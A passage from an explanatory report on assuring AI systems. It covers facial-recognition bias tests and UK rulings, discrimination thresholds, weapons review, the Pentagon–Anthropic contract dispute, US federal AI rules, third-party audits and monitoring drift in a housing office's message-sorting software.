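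Police watchlists are much shorter than 178,000 photographs, which makes false alerts rarer. For a list of 10,000, Mansfield estimates that the software would wrongly flag one Black woman in 920 at a threshold of 0.56 and one in 4,700 at 0.60. For white women, the estimate is below one in 10,000 at both thresholds. With a list of 1,000, the rate is below one in 30,000 for every group, even at 0.56. The difference between groups at the same threshold can therefore be large in one operation and very small in another, depending on the length of the watchlist.

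Mansfield recommends a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible and calls the system "equitable" at that level. Under the study's criteria, a difference between groups counts as equitable if it isn't statistically significant, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who suspects bias. At 0.60, with adjusted face detection, the software recognised 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the true recognition rates were equal, was 0.051. This was just above the 0.050 cutoff for significance, so the system passed. The study's figures imply a 95% interval for the gap of about zero to 14 percentage points.

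False alerts at 0.60 are just as uncertain. With the adjusted settings, the software wrongly matched seven recruits, none of them white. If every walk had carried the same risk, the chance that none would be white was about 1.5% (0.55⁷). That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were in. Still, seven people are far too few to show that the groups face equal risks.

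A match threshold is also meaningful only for the software it belongs to. Essex Police planned to set its cameras at "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but campaigners pointed out that the figure came from the test of NeoFace. Essex uses a different product, from Corsight, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since tested Corsight's software and analysed its errors at thresholds of 40 and 55.

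### Searches of the police database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to compare an image from a security camera or phone with photographs of people they have arrested. Forces make about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million of these photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Forces began making these searches in 2013, but the government didn't commission the independent test until late 2023.

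The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports test results for the database's Cognitec search software. The NPL used images of the 401 people it had recruited in 2022 and a test database of about 180,000 photographs. The columns for each group show how often the software returned at least one wrong person when the right one wasn't in the test database.

| Match threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women |
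|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 15.8% | 20.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 38.6% | 48.0% |

The 9.9% figure comes from about 60 women, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% would be far above the rate for white people.

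Whether a higher threshold makes the searches fairer depends on how fairness is measured. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the gap in wrong-match rates between Black and white women shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, but the ratio grows from about five to one to around 100 to one. Black women are wrongly matched much less often at 0.80, so the ratio alone would be a bad guide. At 0.90 the wrong matches disappear, but the software misses 17% of Black men who are in the database and only 1% of Asian men. Those misses matter if the police are trying to identify a body or a missing person.

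A wrong match harms the person whose old photograph comes up, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search image. The NPL estimated who these people would be if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used, but they would be 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. The test database held equal numbers from each group, so the real share could differ.

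The Home Office said that the bias occurs in "a limited set of circumstances" and that, with police settings, more than 99% of searches find the right person. In the NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences are large. The real database is also about 100 times the size of the one in the test, which gives more chances for a wrong match.

The department's main safeguard is that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match, and that officers need other evidence before they act. The Court of Appeal found this kind of safeguard insufficient for the equality duty in Bridges. The NPL didn't test how well people correct the software's mistakes. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to inspect the searches.

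Police forces had a reason to prefer a lower threshold. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias, because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. It also reports that the bias had been known for more than a year before the Home Office admitted it. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

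In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2025) said the department had commissioned the test so that forces could assure themselves they were meeting the equality duty. The duty requires a force to think properly about discrimination, so a test that finds bias can help the force comply, but the force then has to respond to the result.

The results apply to one version of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database was running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says its later versions are much less biased. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the replacement's test reports that performance doesn't vary significantly between groups at some settings. By November 2026, the Home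 Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The earlier wording is better because a force could still choose other settings.

### The 2026 ruling and the planned law

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in London matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy. The High Court ruled against them in April 2026, in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*.

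The judges found that the policy had fixed the faults identified in Bridges. It allows live cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, and at places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It sets out who can go on a watchlist and requires officers to assess proportionality before each deployment. The judges concluded that these rules are clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

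The ruling is narrow. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached the equality duty. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the court found the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". The court also refused to admit expert reports on how widely the cameras reach and how well they work, because these didn't bear on whether the policy was clear. A force can therefore cite the ruling to support a claim that it has a proper legal basis, but not a claim that its system is accurate or fair. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the judgment that an appeal was planned.

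The government now wants a dedicated law. In November 2026 the Home Office promised a rule that police use must be intelligence-led and proportionate. It also promised independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement reports 173 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime during a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon. These figures are relevant to necessity, but the fall is measured against the year before, not against similar areas without cameras, so the cameras may not have caused it.

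The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) supports the plan but asks how necessity and proportionality will be measured, and who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. On 25 November, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), MPs began examining whether police technology delivers its intended benefits.

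EU legislation goes further. The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few listed purposes, such as finding kidnap victims or people suspected of certain serious crimes. Even then, a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use first. A British police force could therefore use the technology in a way that meets every technical standard but would be illegal in France.

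### Numerical rules in discrimination law

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies issued in 1978, contain a rule that resembles a pass mark. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, officials generally treat the difference as evidence of "adverse impact". A hiring tool that selects 60% of men and 50% of women meets the rule, because the ratio is 83%. If it selected only 45% of women, the ratio would be 75% and the tool would not meet the rule.

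The guidelines treat this as a rule of thumb. The ratio ignores sample size, so a tool that picks three of five men and two of five women fails with a ratio of 67%, even though so small a sample is almost no evidence of a real difference. With thousands of applicants, a tool can meet the rule and still cause concern, because under the guidelines a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

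An employer that meets the rule can still break the law, for example by deliberately rejecting some applicants because of their race. An employer that fails the rule may win if it shows that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, unless the applicant can point to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to use. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases a low priority, but the statute still lets applicants sue.

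The rule also depends on which outcome counts as being selected. Nobody applies it to British police searches, but the NPL's figures illustrate the problem. At a threshold of 0.80, the share of searches without a wrong match is 90.1% for Black women and 100.0% for white men. The ratio is 90%, which would meet a four-fifths rule. The same results would fail the rule if it compared the shares of searches with a wrong match, which are 9.9% for Black women and zero for white men.

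British law has no such number. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts people of a particular race or sex at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The housing office considered a minimum sensitivity of 85% for tenants who write little English and 92% overall. Many of those tenants probably share a foreign nationality or ethnic origin, so the gap could be indirect discrimination. The office couldn't defend it just by showing that staff had always done as badly. It would need to explain why it couldn't reasonably do better, and its defence would be weaker if a cheap remedy were available, such as translating the messages first.

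Using a different cut-off for each ethnic group might close the gap, but it could be direct discrimination, which British law rarely allows an organisation to justify. US law bans employers from using different cut-off scores by race in employment tests. Lowering the cut-off for every message in poor English would probably be easier to defend, because that change would depend on the message rather than the tenant's origin.

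### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds the UK. The United States hasn't ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Reviewers of a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target. Answering the last question for an AI system requires test data. Suppose targeting software picks out 90% of military trucks and wrongly picks out 1% of civilian ones. On a road with equal numbers of each, about 99% of the trucks it selects are military. On a road with 200 civilian trucks for every military one, only 31% of the trucks it selects are military.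 A reviewer could reasonably approve the software for the first road and refuse it for the second, so the approval has to state the conditions it covers.

Approval doesn't make every later attack lawful. For each attack, the commander must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Testers can't measure that in advance, because the advantage depends on the battle.

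The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, adds requirements for weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions that include some operator-supervised defences of ships and bases. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer has to turn the requirement into narrower claims, such as that an operator can stop an attack within a stated number of seconds.

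### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon also disagrees with one of its suppliers over whether the law is a sufficient limit. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can bar a company from defence work.

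The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may do. A good argument for this is that elected officials and courts, not a company's directors, answer for military decisions. Also, a commander can't stop during an operation to ask whether a contract allows the next step.

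Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement in February 2026 that today's best models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On this view, requiring only that a use be lawful is too weak a limit. The Pentagon also partly controls that limit, since Directive 3000.09 is a department policy that it can waive or rewrite.

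Courts have split on the designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The cases concern the designations, so they don't establish that any particular use of Claude would be lawful.

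The Pentagon's position would require evidence that each use is lawful, because a model can't be lawful in general. A contract clause allowing "any lawful use" doesn't provide that evidence by itself. For a weapon, the evidence is a legal review and realistic tests under stated conditions. For surveillance, it is a record of the legal authority for each search, and logs that an independent reviewer can compare with that record.

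Anthropic's two limits require different evidence. The limit on weapons depends on reliability, so tests could in principle settle much of it. Anthropic would first have to state how reliable a model must be, and under what conditions, for it to accept such a use. Otherwise, nobody could show that the models had become good enough. The limit on surveillance is based on the purpose of the use, and greater accuracy would probably strengthen the objection.

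Engineers could also test part of the security argument by installing a locked copy of Claude on the department's own computers and checking whether Anthropic could alter it or switch it off. But if Anthropic couldn't reach that copy, it also couldn't see whether the department was respecting the two limits.

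## Who checks the evidence and who decides to deploy

The housing office now has its test results, its case for the sorting service and its legal assessment, but someone still has to decide whether to switch the software on.

At least three people should take part. A tester reports how the software did on each criterion. A reviewer reads the whole case and recommends deploying the software, deploying it with conditions or sending it back for rework. A named manager then decides whether to deploy it and, if so, signs to accept the residual risk. Because the manager is named, tenants know whom to ask if somebody gets hurt, and the manager has a good reason to read the case before signing. The manager needs the authority to refuse and the budget to pay for fixes. The director of housing would probably qualify, but the project manager, who wants to launch, would not.

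Any conditions on deployment have to be checkable. For example, they could require staff to reread the routine queue the same day, rather than to "remain alert", which nobody can check.

### When the software misses a threshold

Suppose the software passes every test except one. It catches 143 of 179 urgent messages (80%) from tenants who write little English, below the minimum of 85%. The office has four options.

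| Option | What the office would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Ask the supplier to change the software, perhaps by translating messages first | A fair retest needs 179 new urgent messages from these tenants, who send about 100 a year. |
| Narrower use | Have staff sort these tenants' messages and let the software sort the rest | The office needs a reliable way to pick out the messages. |
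| Waiver | Deploy the software anyway and record the reasons | The tenants with the worst service bear the extra risk. |
| Refusal | Have staff keep sorting everything | Staff go on missing 100 urgent messages a year. |

Whether narrowing the use is safer depends on the filter. Suppose the filter recognises 80 of these tenants' 100 urgent messages. Staff would miss 12 of those 80, and the software would miss four of the other 20. That makes 16 misses before anyone rereads the routine queue, compared with the 15 that staff miss now. The true figure could be lower, because the messages the filter doesn't recognise may be the better-written ones.

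The best argument for a waiver is that staff reread the messages. If they catch half of the software's misses, the service will miss ten of the 100 urgent messages, which is better than today. But the director should see the joint test's results for this group before agreeing to a waiver. If the director agrees, the office should record a failed test and an exception with an end date.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

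*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out much of this process for US federal agencies. This memo from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is usually called M-25-21. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services such as housing. The memo does not cover national security systems.

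Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

1. Test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor performance and harm after deployment.
4. Train the people who operate the system.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer affected people a human review and an appeal, when appropriate.
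7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The sign-off is part of the impact assessment, which also has to compare the AI's expected benefit with the existing process. A reviewer from the same agency who had no part in developing the system looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who will accept the risk and sign off. The memo doesn't require the official to answer the comments.

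It also sets no acceptance thresholds. Agencies need a plan to stop using AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and they decide what that level is. An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model may test it by querying the service, or by sending test data to the supplier and getting the results back. The second method is much weaker because the supplier runs the test itself and keeps a copy of the test data.

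There are three ways around some or all of the practices:

- **Waiver.** An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding, in writing, that following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer has to recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.
- **Pilot.** A trial of "limited scale and duration" is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. The memo doesn't say how large or long a pilot can be.
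- **Reclassification.** For some purposes, such as medical diagnosis, the memo presumes that AI is high-impact. An official can decide that a particular use isn't, with written reasons and a public summary. This removes all seven practices at once, and the memo doesn't require yearly renewal.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices. After that, they had to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply. The memo replaced a 2024 version from the Biden administration that was similar in outline. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, points out that the new version dropped the requirements to give public notice in plain language and to let people opt out.

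### What agencies reported

Agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12% were high-impact, and agencies had reclassified another 110, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to judge whether AI was part of the decision at all. That seems right, because a caseworker who sees a risk score can truthfully call it one factor among several even if she almost always follows it.

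FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how federal agencies responded in April. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired or pulled back four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The Energy Department relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which may well be correct for general office assistants. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied.

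These entries are weak evidence of safety, since an agency can fill in a field about testing without having tested well. Waivers were very rare. The Energy Department had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that shouldn't have needed it because the department didn't classify the tool as high-impact. An agency that wants to avoid the practices has less reason to seek a waiver when it can reclassify the use.

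The memo still shaped agency policy in the autumn of 2026, but officials were interpreting it leniently. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for screening job applicants. In August, the federal personnel office said that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably doesn't qualify as high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

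Homeland Security went further in a directive that took effect in September. Its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including the ban on using AI for improper mass surveillance (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, objected that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still cover waivers of the seven practices, but they may not cover waivers of a ban that exists only in the department's directive.

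### Checks by the developer, the deployer and an outsider

The federal reviewer works for the agency that wants to use the AI, so assurance specialists would call the review a second-party check. The developer does a first-party check, and an outsider does a third-party check.

| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can examine the model, its training data and earlier failures | Wants to sell the system |
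| Deployer | Knows the job and has real cases to test on | Often can't see inside the system, and may already have paid for it |
| Outside body | Has no stake in the launch | Depends on others for access, and often for its fee |

The three work best together. CDT (2025), a report on auditing, argues that a company's privileged access allows it to assess itself thoroughly, and that doing so leaves a record outsiders can examine later. An outside assessor for the housing office could relabel 100 of the test messages, rerun the locked software and ask to see every earlier test, including any the software failed. That would cost far less than repeating the whole assessment, and it would catch the most tempting forms of cheating.

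Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance, even for software that ranks job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where a provider needs a check by an independent "notified body" unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the European Commission's common specifications. If neither is available when the duties begin in December 2027, all biometric providers will need an outside check. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator does the check instead of a notified body.

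AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's approval procedure, and an outside body checks it where the product law requires. For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for independent assessment in some situations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

### The Carnegie Mellon trials

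There is little evidence about how well outside reviews of AI projects work. Rachel Kim, Blaine Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed one and tried it out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their process has four parts:

- a matrix that shows what each group, from senior leaders to affected communities, is responsible for at each stage of a project
- interview questions for each group
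- a grading table that rates each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how the team worked and what resulted
- a template for the final report, with an overall grade and recommendations

The lowest overall grade means the assessors had too little access to judge the system. This rule is sensible because it stops a company from avoiding a bad grade by withholding its data.

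The first trial covered a tool that tagged business documents for a large private firm. The researchers interviewed four employees. One said the firm had built the tool because it was keen to show it was doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, who received it badly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. The second trial covered a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. Seven people took part, including three users. One user wanted to know how the tool affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the project, and some knowledge was lost when people left.

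The researchers also gave six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. Most found the process comprehensive and easy to learn. Some worried that different assessors would reach different judgements. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside review.

The trials found real problems, but mostly ones that employees already knew about and were willing to describe. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they tested the interviews much more than the grading of results. By their own scale, they arguably had too little access to grade either tool. They also used the first trial to help design the grading table and then applied the table to the same tool, so the table was bound to fit fairly well.

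Both trials were retrospective reviews of existing projects, so they couldn't show whether the recommendations improve a system. The designers did the assessments themselves, so we don't know whether two independent assessors would agree. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from a market for assurance. The grades compare a project with good practice in general, so a well-run project could earn the top grade even if its system misses too many urgent messages.

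### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but acknowledged that the quality of their services was unclear. Some organisations already offered certificates in AI assurance, but none of them was accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

Officials considered three remedies: certifying individual assessors, certifying methods such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. They chose to begin with individuals. Assurance firms combine methods differently for each client, and officials feared that certifying a method so early would suggest a consensus that didn't exist. The market was also too young and varied for general rules on accrediting firms. This order is reasonable, but it means a certified assessor may still have no agreed standard to apply.

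The roadmap assigned the first steps to a consortium of professional and standards bodies. In its first year, the consortium is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework and list the information that assessors need from their clients. A separate £11 million fund is meant to pay for new assurance methods. The consortium started in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

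The central part of the plan was still active nine months after publication. Its future is less certain because the Prime Minister has split up the department that wrote the plan. Even if the present government keeps the policy, the work could stall, because the roadmap relied on that department to convene the consortium and assess whether training needed more money.

### Access, competence, payment and liability

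**Access.** Companies may withhold information to protect trade secrets or prevent a security leak. Leading AI companies have now promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. An assessor who can query a model but can't see its failed tests may learn very little. Who controls access also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises the question of whether a new US body would have guaranteed access or depend on each laboratory's discretion. A buyer such as the housing office can settle this in its contract before it pays, while it still has some bargaining power.

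**Competence.** The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. A good assessor of the housing software would need to understand sampling, discrimination law and how repair teams work. Few people know all three, so it might make more sense to certify teams than individuals.

An assessor paid by the company whose AI system it assesses may lose that client if the system fails the assessment. Many assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press warns that they can become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims currently rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding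 and protect assessors' independence.

Research on pollution audits provides good evidence that such changes can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether central payment alone would be enough. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of an assurance case.

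**Liability.** If an assessor wrongly passes the housing software and a tenant gets hurt, it is unclear whether the tenant can sue the assessor under English law. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on its accounts to buy shares. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger injured in a crash. A case about repair software that left a gas leak in the wrong queue looks closer to the aircraft case, though a court could disagree.

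Some US proposals would use liability rules to encourage companies to have their AI systems verified. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, describes a system in which the government sets safety standards and licensed private organisations verify that AI systems meet them. Companies that volunteer for verification would get "legal clarity" in return. If that means immunity from lawsuits, people injured by a wrongly certified system couldn't sue the company. It would be fairer to let a company use the certificate as evidence that it took reasonable care, and let the injured person argue that it didn't.

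### Can outside checks become a formality?

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. CDT says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

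The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders couldn't tell them apart from employers that were ignoring the law. The law also sets no limit on the difference between groups, so an audit with terrible results still satisfies this law.

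Supporters of outside checks, such as Fathom, reply that trusting developers to assess their own systems is worse. The New York law is also stronger evidence against narrow scope and missing thresholds than against outside checks. CDT largely accepts this. Its 2025 report says that assessments against defined standards can trigger compulsory fixes or decide whether a product reaches the market. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bogen was pressing for audits that change what companies do, while warning that outside testing alone won't make the most advanced models safe.

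The housing office can give an outside check some force without a new law. It can hire the assessor itself, make the supplier's payment depend on the result, and require the director to publish reasons for overruling a recommendation not to deploy.

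## Keeping the result valid after deployment

Suppose the housing office starts using its software in April. The test covered one version of the software and messages from one period, and by the following winter both may be out of date. This is drift, a change over time in a system, its inputs or its setting that makes old test results less valid.

If the landlord replaces gas boilers with heat pumps, tenants will report faults that are new to the software. Tenants may learn which words get a report marked urgent, and staff who once reread the routine queue carefully may begin to skim it. The supplier may replace the model, perhaps without telling anyone if the software runs on the supplier's computers. A manager may start feeding in transcripts of phone calls, which the description of the use excluded.

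A passing result can become invalid even if the software's error rates stay the same, because the office needs higher sensitivity when fewer of its messages are urgent.

### The "maintain assurance" phase

Kapusta and colleagues call their third phase "maintain assurance". It lasts as long as the system is in use and has ten activities with no fixed order. The organisation monitors the system, collects other information such as complaints and new regulations, and reviews all of it. It controls versions, keeps stakeholders informed, and deals with incidents and new risks. It reassesses the system regularly, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk may have appeared. It also updates its plans and does any other work they call for, such as training operators.

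The phase doesn't include alarm levels or assign anyone to act on them. An organisation could track drift for years without deciding how much is too much. The housing office might fill the gap like this:

| What the office watches | What sets off a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages marked urgent, each week (14% in the test) | Below 9% or above 19% | The duty manager looks for a cause, such as a new web form. |
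| Urgent messages that staff find in the routine queue, each month | Six or more | The duty manager reads them and looks for a pattern. |
| The same count | Eight or more | The office retests the software. |
| Twenty planted messages, each quarter | Staff find fewer than eight | The office adds a second reader. |
| Injuries and gas leaks | One case after a "routine" mark | The duty manager switches the software off until the office knows the cause. |
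| Changes to the model, the cut-off score or the kinds of message | Any change | The office tests before the change takes effect. |
| Date of the last full test | One year ago | The office retests, even if nothing seems wrong. |

The duty manager should be able to switch the software off without asking anyone, because a needless shutdown means some hours of sorting by hand, while a delay could leave a report of a gas leak in the wrong queue. Only the director should be able to switch it back on, because the manager who switched it off may be under pressure to get it running again.

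*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* suggests measuring how long a full shutdown takes. For the housing office, that time would include rereading messages the software had already sorted. The routine queue could still hold about 660 of them from the previous ten working days, and rereading them would take someone 11 hours at a minute each.

When the supplier offers an update, the office can run the old and new versions side by side for a month. If they disagree on 50 of the 1,667 messages, staff only have to label those 50 to see which version did better. This can catch a bad update with little labeling, but it can't replace a full test, because both versions may miss the same messages and a month brings only about 83 urgent ones.

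The office also needs a baseline of the system's usual inputs and error rates. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a concept paper on UK government AI, proposes treating the first weeks of live use as a separate phase. In this phase, the team records the baseline, sets alarm levels and formally hands the system over to the people who will run it. This is sensible, although nobody has yet tested whether it improves results. A baseline recorded in April could cause false alarms in January if inputs change with the season, and any fault present from the first day would be treated as normal. The office should therefore keep the original acceptance thresholds as well as the baseline.

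AI agents can change between runs without an update, so Richard and colleagues recommend giving the evidence about them an expiry condition and a named owner.

### Setting an alarm level

In the office's assurance case, the software misses 80 urgent messages a year, and staff who reread the routine queue find half of them, or about 3.3 a month. If a change in the messages doubled the software's misses to 160 a year and staff still caught half, they would find about 6.7 a month.

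Monthly counts vary by chance, so a bad month doesn't prove that anything has changed. The table uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events.

| Alarm level (finds in a month) | False alarms if nothing has changed | Average time to notice a doubling | Extra urgent messages left waiting by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One every 8 months | 1.5 months | 5 |
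| 8 | One every 4 years | 2.8 months | 9 |
| 10 | One every 35 years | 7.3 months | 24 |

The right alarm level depends on what the office does in response. Reading six messages takes a few minutes, so one false alarm every eight months is little burden. A full retest takes nearly four months of messages, and an office that ordered one every eight months would soon start ignoring the alarm. The office therefore has one level for a quick look and a higher one for a retest.

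The alarm counts only the misses that staff find, so it won't go off if they stop looking. If reviewers caught a tenth of the misses instead of half, they would find about 1.3 a month even after the doubling, and an alarm set at six would go off about once in 33 years. A falling count could mean that the software has improved or that nobody is reading the queue, and the planted messages make it possible to tell which.

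The other misses come to light late or never. A repair team may open the message ten working days later, or the tenant may ring to complain. If the tenant mops up a leak and says nothing, there is no record of the miss. Checking a random sample doesn't help much, because only about one in 430 messages would be an urgent one that both the software and the staff had missed, so a sample of 500 would contain about one.

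The share of messages marked urgent is available immediately, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answers. It would quickly reveal a broken web form. But doubling the software's misses would lower the share only from 14.1% to 13.7%, a drop of one or two messages a week that nobody would notice.

Warnings are also harder to check in medicine, because treatment can change the outcome they predicted. If a doctor responds to a warning by giving antibiotics early, the patient may never become seriously ill, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

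### The Epic sepsis model

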